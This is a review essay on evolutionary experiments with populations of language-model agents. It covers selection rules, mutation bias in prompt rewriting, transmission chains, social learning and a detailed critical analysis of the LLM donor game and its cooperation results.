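In most games, however, *r* depends on the other agents in the population. If one agent like Y, which plays tit for tat, is among eleven agents like X, which always keep, and each pair plays six rounds, Y gets 55 points and each X gets 70. With three Ys in the population of twelve, each Y gets 81 points and each X gets 78. Selection therefore works against Y until there are three Ys, a number they can reach only by chance. Yet Traulsen and Hauert's general formula gives a single Y an 11% chance of taking over in the Moran process, compared with 8.3% for a neutral newcomer. A single X among eleven Ys has less than a 1% chance.

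They also give a rule of thumb for large populations under weak selection. A type that does well only once it is common is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer if its advantage begins at a share below one third. Y's advantage over X begins at one ninth.

### How variety disappears and returns

All five rules reduce variety, because the texts of removed agents are lost and copies duplicate existing ones. With the roulette wheel, two new agents have the same parent with probability 1/*N* even when all scores are equal. The probability that two randomly chosen agents are of different types is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/*N* each generation. Without new mutations, it halves in about 20 generations with 30 agents and in about eight with 12. A Moran process with 12 agents needs about 50 replacements to halve it.

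When researchers keep only the top-scoring half of the agents each round, the original strategies disappear quickly. If scores were pure luck, only one founding agent in 16 would remain after four rounds. Later variety has to come from revision, but the newcomers may resemble each other because they all read the same survivors' strategies.

To measure the effect of chance, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral condition in which they removed two of the 20 agents at random each round and chose the parents at random. After 25 rounds, an average of 6.7 of the 20 lineages were left, where a lineage is all the agents whose prompts descend from one founding agent. Selection usually speeds up such losses, because most new agents then descend from a few successful ones.

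Copying alone cannot bring back a type that has died out, so an attitude lost from Willis and colleagues' populations, which have no mutation, cannot return. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour* gives each of a user's two labels a 0.25% chance of random change per generation. In a population of 512, that is about 2.6 changes per generation, enough to keep reintroducing lost types, so no type becomes permanently fixed.

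When strategies are written as free text, a lost strategy can also return through the model's training. A model that has learned tit for tat from its training data can write it again after every agent that used it has gone, if the revision prompt gives it enough freedom. But a strategy held by only one agent can easily die out, even if it is better than the others. In a Moran population of 12, a single agent with 10% higher fitness takes over in only 13% of cases.

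### When harming others pays

If places are limited, an agent can improve its position by lowering other agents' scores as well as by raising its own. Suppose Z can give up 2 of its 40 points to remove 4 of Y's 41. Z then has 38 points and Y has 37. If the top two agents survive, Z survives instead of Y, and the population's total score has fallen by 6 points.

The same move is a mistake under roulette-wheel selection, where it reduces Z's share of the wheel from 23.4% to 23.0%. Under the Fermi rule, Z does better in comparisons with Y but worse in comparisons with W and X. If agents leave only through bankruptcy, the move brings Z closer to bankruptcy, and Z gains only if the damage to Y moves Z up into the group of possible parents. Keeping the top half therefore gives the clearest reason to attack a close rival.

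Vallinder and Hughes offered this exchange in one version of their game, in which a donor could spend *x* units to take away 2*x* of the recipient's. They intended it as a punishment for agents who gave too little. But the agents knew that the more successful half would survive, and they could see how much the recipient had, so they could also use the option to weaken rivals.

Harm is much less attractive when its victims are a small part of the competition. If an agent pays *c* points to take *h* points from one of the *N* − 1 others, the average score of those others falls by *h*/(*N* − 1). The agent gains on that average only if

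*h* > *c* × (*N* − 1).

The damage only has to exceed the cost in a population of two, but it has to be more than eleven times the cost in a population of 12.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the same effect of population size. X beats Y by 10 points to 5 over six rounds, although two Ys playing each other would get 18 each. If X and Y are the whole population, X wins. A single X among eleven Ys still beats every opponent, but it averages 10 points per match, while the Ys average almost 17. Willis and colleagues observed a similar pattern in ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies, which reduced their own payoffs against cooperative partners but reduced the partners' payoffs more.

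### Selection among groups

So far, agents have competed in a single population. If a population consists of groups, cooperators can do worse than defectors in every mixed group and still do better overall. For example, suppose two groups of four play a public goods game. Each player starts with one point, which cooperators contribute and defectors keep. Each group then doubles its contributions and shares them equally among all its members. If each group has two cooperators, cooperators end up with 1 point each and defectors with 2. If all four cooperators are in one group, they end up with 2 points each, while the four defectors in the other group end up with 1.

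*The cancellation effect at the group level* defines group selection models as those in which defectors do better than cooperators within a group, but groups with more cooperators do better than other groups. For selection among groups to outweigh selection within them, the groups must differ enough in their share of cooperators, and the more successful groups must contribute more to later generations. Migration weakens selection among groups by making them more alike.

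Traulsen and Nowak worked out a precise condition in 2006 for a model in which agents reproduce within groups and a group that grows to its maximum size can split in two, displacing another group. If a cooperative act costs *c* and gives a benefit *b*, then with weak selection and rare splitting, group selection favours cooperation when

*b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*,

where *n* is the maximum size of a group and *m* is the number of groups. With ten groups of up to four agents, the benefit must be more than 1.4 times the cost. With ten groups of up to 64, it must be more than 7.4 times the cost. Many small groups are therefore best for cooperation in this model. The condition also assumes that every group competes equally with every other. If cooperative groups competed mainly with each other, they would gain less from being cooperative.

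Dividing a population into groups does not always increase cooperation, though. *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* simulates repeated games among 120 agents and varies the size and number of the groups together. Division increased cooperation when the benefit of cooperating was low, reduced it when the benefit was intermediate, and made no difference when the benefit was high. A single group of two agents cooperated very little, as one would expect when each agent's only partner is also its only competitor.

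*Evaluating Collective Behaviour* suggests that group selection probably explains why users with a collective attitude remain common in two of its games when groups have four members, but not when they have 64. Collective users are more likely to be grouped only with each other when groups are small. If half the population is collective, the chance that a collective user's partners are all collective too is one in eight in a group of four and practically zero in a group of 64.

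This explanation seems incomplete. The groups form at random and break up after each game, so a selfish user has the same one-in-eight chance of meeting three collective partners. Increasing the number of games per generation from four to 16 also hardly changed the results, although the researchers expected more games to average out lucky groups. Collective users probably do well in large part because of how other members react to them. Many of the strategies cooperate only if enough others did so in the previous round, and one agent's choice is a much larger share of the total among four players than among 64.

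## How a model rewrites an inherited strategy

After X and Y survived the first generation of the invented population, a model was given their two sentences and generated "Keep in the first round, then copy the partner's last move", a coherent combination of their strategies. Random changes to the letters of an English sentence would nearly always produce gibberish, so evolving text requires a source of mutations that can write meaningful sentences. But such a source, unlike the random flips in Axelrod's strings, may favour some strategies over others.

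### From mutated programs to mutated prompts

Researchers used language models to mutate computer programs before they used them to mutate prompts. Genetic programming, an older method, evolves programs by replacing random pieces of them with other random pieces. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Gordon and colleagues (2022) had a language model make the changes instead, because they wanted mutation to be "more like a human than a stochastic event". Their model had learned from programmers' edits to real code and the short notes describing those edits, so it could predict a plausible edit when given a program and a note. According to *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023), the system picked the note for each mutation at random from a fixed list of generic ones. The model then used what it had learned about code to make the edit.

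*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) evolves both the prompt for a task and the instruction for rewriting prompts, but its way of evaluating the results stays fixed. In one of its methods, "Lamarckian mutation", the working that a model writes while solving a problem can feed into a new prompt. The method is named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives.

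These methods give researchers little control over how far a mutation changes behaviour. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to rewrite the description of a policy with low, medium or high mutation strength and then translate the new description into a program. The strength setting systematically changed the kinds of edits the model made. For small to moderate changes in behaviour, editing the description preserved more of the parent's fitness than other mutations that changed behaviour equally. The experiments with agent populations have no such setting, so the size of a change depends on the wording of the revision prompt and on chance.

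### Three revision prompts

Vallinder and Hughes give the model the most information. Their revision prompt presents the six survivors' strategies and scores as "advice", with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." The new agent also has the rules of the game and the goal of finishing with as many units as possible, and it must reason briefly about what would make a successful strategy before it answers. The strategies became more complex over the generations. In the tenth, one Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent gave weights of 76%, 19% and 5% to the three earlier donations it could see. A model combining six pieces of advice can easily accumulate such details whether or not they earn it more units.

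Suzuki and Arita's revision prompt gives the model one parent's sentence and asks for a version of at most ten words, with a tone randomly chosen to be more cooperative or more selfish. The prompt contains no information about the prisoner's dilemma or the parent's payoff, so a successful selfish character is as likely to become more cooperative as an unsuccessful one. The model does seem to use some words especially often. Of the seven dominant sentences that Suzuki and Arita list for one run, six contain the word "growth", and these describe both cooperative and selfish characters. Some of this repetition may be due to common descent.

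Pilgrim and colleagues also use a single parent. Their revision prompt begins "Rewrite the following system prompt with variation" and allows the model to change the structure, constraints, sentences and framing. It gives no information about payments, scores or bankruptcy, but the model learns the task from the original prompt, which describes an assistant for "an arithmetic-answering service". The model can easily guess that such a service should give correct answers, and may add an instruction to check them without knowing whether anyone pays for accuracy.

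| Experiment | Parents of a new text | Model sees scores | Model knows the rules | Imposed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Six | Yes | Yes | Towards a successful strategy |
| Suzuki and Arita | One | No | No | Cooperative or selfish, at random |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | One | No | No, only the task | None |
| *Evaluating Collective Behaviour* | None; a label changes at random | No model involved | No model involved | None |

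For the simulated users in the last row, by contrast, a program mutates the labels and no model revises anything. If the program draws every label with equal probability, mutation alone would make each of the six types a sixth of the population on average. The same calculation for a revision prompt requires knowing how often the model turns a selfish text into a cooperative one, and the reverse.

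### Mutation bias

A revision prompt has a mutation bias if revision tends to push strategy texts in one direction even when nothing is selected. Suppose that every text is either generous or stingy. Revision makes a stingy text generous with probability *a*, and a generous text stingy with probability *b*. Without selection, the generous share settles where the two flows balance, at

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

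If *a* is 6% and *b* is 2%, this share is 75%. Each round of revision multiplies the population's distance from this share by 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.92, so a population that starts half generous is 64% generous after ten rounds. Vallinder and Hughes consider whether such a bias contributed to their results. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous.

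Hiding the scores from the model does not remove the bias. In Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition, where agents were removed and copied at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although the rise was not statistically significant with ten runs. Suzuki and Arita chose the direction of each revision at random, but this guarantees only that the instructions are balanced. The model may still change a sentence more when the instruction calls for cooperation than when it calls for selfishness. A character that is already as selfish as ten words allow can also hardly become more so, so revision at either extreme leads mostly back towards the middle.

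Experiments with people have shown that small biases can have large effects when a language passes from learner to learner. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes chains in which each participant learned an artificial language from the previous participant's output. Unpredictable variation in the language gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak tendency to remove it. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites similar results for language models, whose subtle biases grow when one model repeatedly learns from another's output.

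### What happens without selection

Transmission chains, which work like the game of telephone, isolate the effect of a model's rewriting. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave a story to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, asked for a shorter version, and repeated the request with each answer until they had three retellings. They ran five chains in each of five experiments, using material from earlier studies with people. ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of content people had kept. Threat-related statements survived at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements. The difference was about 32 points for social information over other information, 12 for negative events over positive ones, and 6 for details that fit gender stereotypes over details that did not. ChatGPT mostly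 turned ambiguous details, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, into negative ones.

Most of the change happened in the first retelling, perhaps because a request to shorten a story mainly removes material. Prompts to revise a strategy also let the model add material, and a second study is closer to them in that respect. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* compared four instructions in populations of ten agents over ten generations, with five simulations for each instruction. Stories within a generation became more alike when agents had to repeat a story, make minor changes or combine two stories. The fourth instruction, to maximise the difference, prevented this. Stories became similar fastest when every agent read every other agent's work. Vallinder and Hughes's newcomers likewise share all their sources.

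Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured where such chains lead. They took 20 texts written by people and had six models rephrase them, take inspiration from them or continue them. Each chain had 50 steps, and with five repetitions there were 1,800 chains. For each property of a text, such as how positive it was, they fitted a straight line:

final value = *I* + *s* × initial value.

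If the intercept *I* is 0.4 and the slope *s* is 0.2, a text that starts at 1 ends at 0.6, and one that starts at 0 ends at 0.4. If both chains continued, they would approach *I* / (1 − *s*), which is 0.5. Perez and colleagues call this value the attractor's position and 1 − *s* its strength. They found an attractor for every model, task and property. Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero. Attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, so a freer instruction gave the model's own tendencies more influence.

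If strategy texts behave in the same way, free rewriting "with variation" should have a stronger mutation bias than a ten-word rephrasing. Nobody seems to have tested this. The measure of strength shows how little a chain's final text depends on its starting text, but final texts can still differ widely when strength is high. With two Llama 3 models, for example, positivity settled into two clusters, which a single attractor position cannot describe.

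The effect of a single revision poorly predicts the effect of many. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. Measuring the mutation bias of a revision prompt therefore requires applying it repeatedly.

Those models are from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones show similar tendencies. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through a chain of 100 Gemini 3.0 Flash agents, each told to share "the important parts" with the next. On average across 100 chains, 8.8 of the article's 26 facts remained at the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. Names and places lasted longest, while percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. Texts ended up moderately confident whether they started out very certain or very doubtful. Vallinder and Hughes's strategies,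 in contrast, gained percentages over the generations, so prompting a model to revise a text into a usable plan may have quite different effects from prompting it for a summary.

A chain of rewrites can also start repeating itself. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase sentences 50 times. When the model always picked the most likely token, it usually began to repeat earlier sentences after a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". Random sampling produced many more different sentences. Alternating between two prompts or two models increased the variety further, although some sentences still recurred.

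In the most direct test of mutation by prompting, *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mutate small programs for moving around a grid, and accepted every valid result. They tried 50 wordings of the instruction on three starting programs, with 300 mutations per chain. To compare the programs' structure, they replaced details such as "left" or "move forward" with placeholders. Half of the chains produced no more than about ten different structures, while random mutation of the kind used in genetic programming produced about 143.

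The number of structures depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures over 30 chains, while "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to 1.7. The number also varied by model. With the same four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as one structure and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning as many as 225, although each combination of model and instruction had only one chain.

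Gurkan and colleagues conclude that the model pulls programs towards a few favoured forms. The counts do not quite establish this, because 1.7 structures per chain could also mean that the model copies faithfully and chains mostly keep the structure they started with. A test would be whether chains with different starting programs converge on the same forms. The difference matters for a population of agents because faithful copying helps selection accumulate small improvements, while a pull towards favoured forms can work against selection.

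Some evidence on how selection and bias interact comes from models that train on each other's output, which changes their weights as well. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) found that the language of successive LLaMA-2 models moved toward a common pattern with regular word forms and fewer kinds of sentences, but did so about half as fast when the researchers filtered the training text for quality. Filtering is a form of selection, and here it slowed the effect of the bias without removing it.

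### Informed revision and blind mutation

Biologists call mutation blind because an organism's needs do not make useful mutations more likely. A random change of label is blind in this sense, and so is Suzuki and Arita's random choice of tone. In Pilgrim and colleagues' work, payment does not guide the revision, but a good understanding of the task does. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the model works from the goal, the rules and the scores, and reasons before it writes. This is like a student reading the notes of six successful predecessors and trying to improve on them, which most people would call learning.

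In their work on human culture, Richerson and Boyd use the term guided variation for cases where people inherit a practice, adjust it through their own experience or reasoning, and pass on the adjusted version. A farmer might learn from a parent when to plant, get better results by planting a week earlier, and teach the new date. Unlike selection, guided variation can change a population in which everyone starts out the same. If twelve agents have identical sentences, removing six and copying the others changes nothing. But if a model that understands the game writes the six replacements, all six may improve on the old sentence.

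A model that knows the rules might write an excellent strategy in the first generation if it had more time to reason. An improvement over ten generations could then come mostly from thinking repeatedly about the same problem, with the removal of low scorers contributing little. This is a good reason to hesitate before calling the result "evolution", because the term credits the population with work that a single model could have done.

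Lewontin's three principles don't specify where new variants come from, so guided variation can meet all three. If deliberate changes ruled out evolution, human culture would not evolve either. Vallinder and Hughes write that cultural evolution often involves "selection and design by intelligent agents".

*Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* distinguishes two schools among researchers of human culture. The Californian school gives selection a central role, while the Parisian school emphasises how people transform what they pass on. Researchers in the Parisian school would see a bias in rewriting as one of the main causes of cultural change and worth studying for itself, but an experimenter who wants to measure selection has to treat the same bias as a source of error.

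An informed model receives the survivors' advice but not that of the agents that were removed, so it cannot identify what set the survivors apart. If all twelve agents began by donating half their units, the six survivors' advice would include this too, even if it had nothing to do with their success. The scores also depend partly on luck and on partners that may be gone in the next generation. The model's new strategy is therefore a guess, and only play against the new population can test it.

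"Evolution" is a fair description of all these experiments, but selection explains less of the outcome the more information the model has. How much less is unknown, because none of the three studies reports varying the model's information while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could easily do this in Vallinder and Hughes's design by shuffling the scores among the survivors before showing them to the newcomers.

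### When agents choose whom to copy

In these experiments, the researchers' code decides which agents have offspring and what the newcomers read. In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) left such decisions to the agents. Each agent has a collection of skill files, which are written procedures for a task. In each round, it can revise one of its files, copy one from a peer or do neither before working on its own task. Thinking, revising, copying and working all use tokens from the same budget.

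One definition of recursive social improvement sets two conditions. Agents must revise the skills they copy and pass on the revised versions, and the population must do better than agents who cannot see each other but use the same total number of tokens. The second condition is strict, but without it a population could look better just because it had searched more.

The researchers first tried a simpler task, in which agents had no strategy to revise. Ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with different average payoffs, and could look at a peer's last choice and its result. A conventional algorithm earned clearly more when it could observe peers. Three language models (Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B) did not. They earned between 30% and 52% less per token than they did alone, although only the drop for GPT-OSS-20B was statistically significant.

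In 93% of comparable cases, the option that a GPT-OSS-20B agent copied was better than the best it had found itself, so copying bad choices was not the problem. But the agents soon converged on a few good options and stopped looking for better ones. Qwen agents also used so many tokens deciding whom to observe that they often ran out, and they completed a choice in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when they worked alone. Reserving tokens for the choice and forcing agents to explore corrected these faults, but still did not give the models a reliable advantage over solo learners.

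In the main experiment, populations of five agents improved their skill files over 49 rounds on a benchmark that tests whether answers follow detailed instructions. With equal numbers of tokens, populations that could copy scored higher than solo learners by 0.14 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference was statistically significant (standard errors of 0.35 and 0.85, over six populations each). Copying did help GLM find good skills sooner, and GPT-OSS used about a third fewer tokens for learning.

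Copying also narrowed the search. By the end, the five skills in a GPT-OSS population descended from a single early revision on average, compared with almost five among solo learners. GLM populations that spread four observations over the whole run finished 2.4 points above those that made all four in the first ten rounds, probably because peers had little worth copying that early. Newcomers in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment avoid this problem because they read advice only after a full generation of play.

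The agents seem to choose poorly between copying a strategy and revising it. When a simple program made that choice, even at random, populations used less than a quarter of the learning tokens that a strong solo method used and finished within about one percentage point of it. Populations may therefore work better when code chooses the parents than when agents do, at least with models like these.

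Larger models can gain a lot from each other when the information they share is new. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) gave five agents the same eight hidden mathematical functions and a message board that nobody told them to use. Of 13 models, three improved substantially. Google's Argon 4 rose from 0.63 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. Each agent could test a function at only eight points, but five agents could pool results from up to 40. In Jha and colleagues' main experiment, all the agents learned from the same 100 examples, so copying a skill gave them no new data.

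## Cooperation through reputation: the donor game

In a donor game, one agent gives and the other only receives, so any reward for the donor has to come later, from a third agent that has learned of the gift. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity. Vallinder and Hughes tested whether language-model agents would develop it over several generations without being programmed with a concept of reputation.

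### Why it matters whom an agent refused

In the standard game, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give the recipient a larger benefit *b*. The simplest reputation rule is image scoring. Each gift raises the donor's score, each refusal lowers it, and donors give only to recipients whose score is high enough. If a later donor knows an agent's score with probability *q*, a gift that costs *c* now brings back *qb* on average. Giving therefore pays when

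*qb* > *c*.

Vallinder and Hughes doubled every donation, so *b* is 2*c*, and giving pays if later donors know the score more than half the time.

Under this condition, image scoring keeps out free riders, who accept gifts and never give, but not agents that give to everyone, including free riders. While everybody is giving, these agents earn the same as image scorers, so they can spread by drift. Once they are common, free riders can profit from their gifts. Game theorists call these indiscriminate givers second-order free riders because they leave punishment to others.

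Image scoring also penalizes agents that punish free riders, because refusing to help a free rider lowers an agent's own score, and the next donor may then refuse to help that agent. *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* (Okada, 2020) calls this the scoring dilemma. Mistakes can also start a series of refusals. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), for example, models donors who intend to give but sometimes fail to do so. If others judge by image scoring, one such failure can lead another donor to refuse, which lowers that donor's score and can lead to a further refusal.

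Judging a donor by the recipient's reputation as well as by the donor's action solves this problem. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* divides a social norm into an action rule, which prescribes how to treat others, and an assessment rule, which updates their reputations. Under all four assessment rules below, a donor earns a good reputation by giving to a good recipient and a bad one by refusing to. The rules differ only when the recipient has a bad reputation.

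| Assessment rule | Donor refuses a bad recipient | Donor gives to a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Bad | Good |
| Simple standing | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad |

*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* lists the last three as the major norms that use information about the recipient. Justified punishment means that a good agent can refuse to help a bad one and keep its good reputation. According to Vallinder and Hughes, eight norms can keep cooperation stable when reputations are either good or bad, and all eight include justified punishment.

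### Twelve agents and a short record

Each of the 12 agents starts with 10 units. In every round, a program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair decides how many of its units to give the other. Roles alternate, so over 12 rounds each agent is the donor six times and the recipient six times.

Before deciding, the donor sees a short record, which Vallinder and Hughes call a trace. In their example from round 4, the trace shows that the recipient gave away 60% of its resources in round 3, that the agent who received this gift had given 50% in round 2, and that the agent who received the round 2 gift had given 50% in round 1. This is just enough information for justified punishment, because if the recipient gave nothing last round, the donor can check whether the agent it refused had been stingy too. Vallinder and Hughes considered showing the full history, but the models they tried did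 not seem able to use it.

They also write that no agent ever faces a partner it has met before, which cannot be literally true. Each agent has 12 meetings, but because roles alternate, it can meet only the six others that receive when it gives and give when it receives. It must therefore meet each of them twice on average, perhaps once in each role. This probably matters little, because the donation prompt includes none of the donor's own past meetings except any that happen to appear in the trace.

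Each generation plays the game twice, with the roles swapped, and the six agents with the highest average survive. Vallinder and Hughes see the ten generations of a run as an idealised version of companies releasing one model after another. They ran the experiment five times with each of three models.

### What a score measures

The score for cooperation is the average number of units per agent at the end of the game. If nobody gives anything, it stays at 10. If everyone always gives everything, the total rises by half in the first round and doubles in each of the other 11, so the average ends at

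10 × 1.5 × 2¹¹ = 30,720.

If every agent always gives half, donors go from 10 units to 5 in the first round, and recipients go from 10 to 20. The recipients then give 10 of their 20 units, which leaves them with 10 and brings the original donors to 25. After 12 rounds, the agents that received last have about 577 units and the others about 211, an average of 394. The gap is due entirely to luck, and the second game removes it.

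In general, let every donor give a share *d*. An agent keeps 1 − *d* of its units when it gives, and receives 2*d* times its partner's units a round later. The total soon grows by a constant factor *g* per round, which satisfies *g*² = 2*dg* + (1 − *d*), so

*g* = *d* + √(1 − *d* + *d*²).

| Share given every time | Growth per round | Average after 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 |
| 20% | 1.12 | 37 |
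| 40% | 1.27 | 172 |
| 50% | 1.37 | 394 |
| 60% | 1.47 | 931 |
| 80% | 1.72 | 5,413 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 30,720 |

Every ten percentage points of extra giving multiplies the final average score by about 1.9 to 2.4. Because the score grows roughly exponentially with generosity, moderate differences in behaviour look enormous on a chart of units.

The same arithmetic shows why free-riding is tempting. If 11 agents always give half and one never gives, the free rider finishes with about 490 units on average and the others with about 220, so the free rider is certain to survive. If the others instead refuse to give to any agent that gave nothing in the previous round, the free rider ends with 10 units, or 20 if it receives first.

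A selfish agent can also gain by giving. Suppose each donor gives the same percentage that the recipient gave a round earlier. An agent that raises its gift by one percentage point loses 1% of its own units and gains 2% of the next donor's. The agent profits whenever the next donor holds more than half as many units as it does. Only a gift in the last round is sure to bring no return, and the agents did not know which round was last.

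### Fifteen runs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best by far. Its average rose over the generations in three of the five runs, while the other two failed to establish cooperation. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no overall trend, and several of its runs rose for a while before collapsing. GPT-4o declined in all five runs, but it started so low that the absolute change was tiny.

In Vallinder and Hughes's 2025 AAMAS paper, the scales on the charts of single runs reach 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. If all agents gave the same constant share, they would need to give about 81%, 55% and 21% respectively to reach these values. The 150-fold difference in units therefore corresponds to a roughly fourfold difference in generosity, which is still large. The top of Claude's scale is less than a fifth of the possible maximum.

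In the best Claude run, the average donation grew by 4.35% per generation. If this growth is relative, it would take a population from 54% to 79% by the tenth generation. At constant giving, the average would rise from about 550 units to about 5,000.

Claude's five runs differed before any selection took place. In the first generation, agents gave an average of 44% and 47% in the two runs that failed, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may be bound to end in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold. These figures fit that suggestion, but five runs are very few for locating a threshold, and Gemini's agents did not become much more generous although they started almost as generously as Claude's.

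The 2024 paper states that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but also that its success "is not guaranteed". The second statement is better supported, since three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%. The supplement plots ten more Claude runs with the same settings but doesn't count how many succeeded. The most consistent result in the experiment was GPT-4o's decline. By 2025 Vallinder and Hughes were more careful, describing an "overall trend" towards cooperation with substantial variance between runs. In the press, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude AI cooperates better than OpenAI and Google models, study finds* kept the stronger claim and describes Claude as "consistently developing stable cooperation patterns".

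When donations were multiplied by 1.5 or 3 instead of 2, cooperation still rose with Claude, changed little with Gemini and fell with GPT-4o. This is expected from the theory, in which giving benefits the donor if *q* is above two thirds with the lower multiplier and above one third with the higher one. Every donor sees the recipient's last gift from the second round on, so *q* should exceed both thresholds.

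The length of the trace mattered more. When donors saw only the recipient's last gift, Claude's rise was smaller and the gains in some Gemini runs disappeared. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that longer traces may allow agents to follow more complex norms, such as justified punishment, or may simply give donors more information about how generous the population is.

### What the evolved strategies do

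Claude's strategies gained the most detail over the generations. A typical first-generation Claude agent started by giving 40% and then gave the average of the donations in the trace, within limits of 10% and 70%. If every agent followed this rule, they would all give 40% for the whole game.

One tenth-generation Claude agent started by donating 62%. It then gave a weighted average of the donations in the trace plus 19 percentage points, up to a maximum of 89%. If everyone followed this rule, donations would rise from 62% to 81% in the second round and reach the maximum in the third. The added 19 points cause this rise because they make each agent give more than the average it sees.

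GPT-4o's strategies instead kept donations low. One tenth-generation agent started at 6%, raised its gift by 7 points if any donor in the trace had given over 50%, lowered it by 4 if any had given under 25%, and always stayed between 6% and 42%. A population of such agents would give 6% in every round and finish with about 14 units each. They would never raise their gifts, since none could give more than 42%. Another GPT-4o agent gave nothing to recipients whose trace averaged below 25%, but its own first gift was only 6%. Copies of this agent would stop giving to each other after the first round.

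Other clauses had no effect because of the game's length. Besides the agent that planned for the last 14% of rounds, one Claude agent intended to raise its percentages every three rounds until round 15 and then lower them, but the game ended at round 12. A strategy's greater complexity is therefore weak evidence that it is better adapted.

Vallinder and Hughes believe that Claude's populations accumulated increasingly complex ways to punish free riders, partly by using second-order information about how the recipient's earlier partner had behaved. The Claude strategy with the 19 extra points does punish free riders. A recipient that gave nothing in the previous round gets only 25%, while generous agents can get 89%. But the strategy uses the second-order information backwards.

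Suppose everyone has been giving 89% except one free rider, and agent A punishes the free rider by giving it only 25%. In the next round, a donor with this strategy meets A. The donor puts a weight of 76% on A's gift of 25%, 19% on the free rider's gift of 0% and 5% on the gift of 89% before that. With the extra 19 points, A gets about 42%. If A had given 25% to a generous agent instead, it would have got about 59%. The donor treats justified punishment more harshly than plain stinginess because it counts the free rider's bad record against the agent that punished the free rider.

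Hughes reported something similar in an early 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*. In preliminary tests, Claude seemed to punish agents that had refused to donate to a free rider as much as it punished free riders themselves. This makes it more likely that longer traces helped by showing donors how generous the population was than by allowing justified punishment.

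Later models may have the same weakness by default. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) gave GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a three-player game, the consequences of actions and everyone's reputation, then asked them to judge the actions. Both models approved of cooperation and disapproved of defection in almost every case, much as image scoring does, even though they were prompted to consider all possible consequences for payoffs and reputations.

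### Punishment that almost nobody used

A refusal is a mild punishment, because the recipient keeps what it has. In a second version of the experiment, a donor could also spend *x* to destroy 2*x* of the recipient's units. The prompt included the warning "Bear in mind that others may punish you too." In experiments with people, the option to punish can support cooperation.

| Model | Encounters with punishment | Average resources compared with the first version |
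|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little changed |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

Gemini's agents punished in one encounter out of seven, and the scale of their chart shrank from 600 units to 40. Each unit a donor spends on punishment removes three from the population, and those units can no longer grow through later donations. Vallinder and Hughes do not distinguish punishment of stinginess from attempts to weaken rivals.

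Claude's result is harder to explain. More of its runs improved substantially than in the first version, and Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude can "make use of" the punishment option to achieve higher scores. But its agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. With six donors in each of 12 rounds, two games per generation, ten generations and five runs, there were 7,200 encounters, so Claude's agents punished about four times in total.

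So few punishments could not have removed many free riders. The threat of punishment may have deterred free riding by itself. The warning in the prompt may also have led agents to write more generous strategies from the start, even if nobody would have carried out the threat. Or the second set of five runs may have happened to include more favourable starts, which is plausible given how much the first five differed. Vallinder and Hughes do not report a test that keeps the warning but blocks the punishment, or a comparison of first-generation donations in the two versions. Either would help to tell these explanations apart.

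### Three explanations for Claude's rise

Vallinder and Hughes consider three possible reasons why only Claude's populations became more cooperative. The first is that Claude's agents start out more generous, and this generosity spreads as donors respond to each other. Claude's first donations were higher than GPT-4o's but not much higher than Gemini's, so a generous start does not seem to be sufficient, though it may be necessary.

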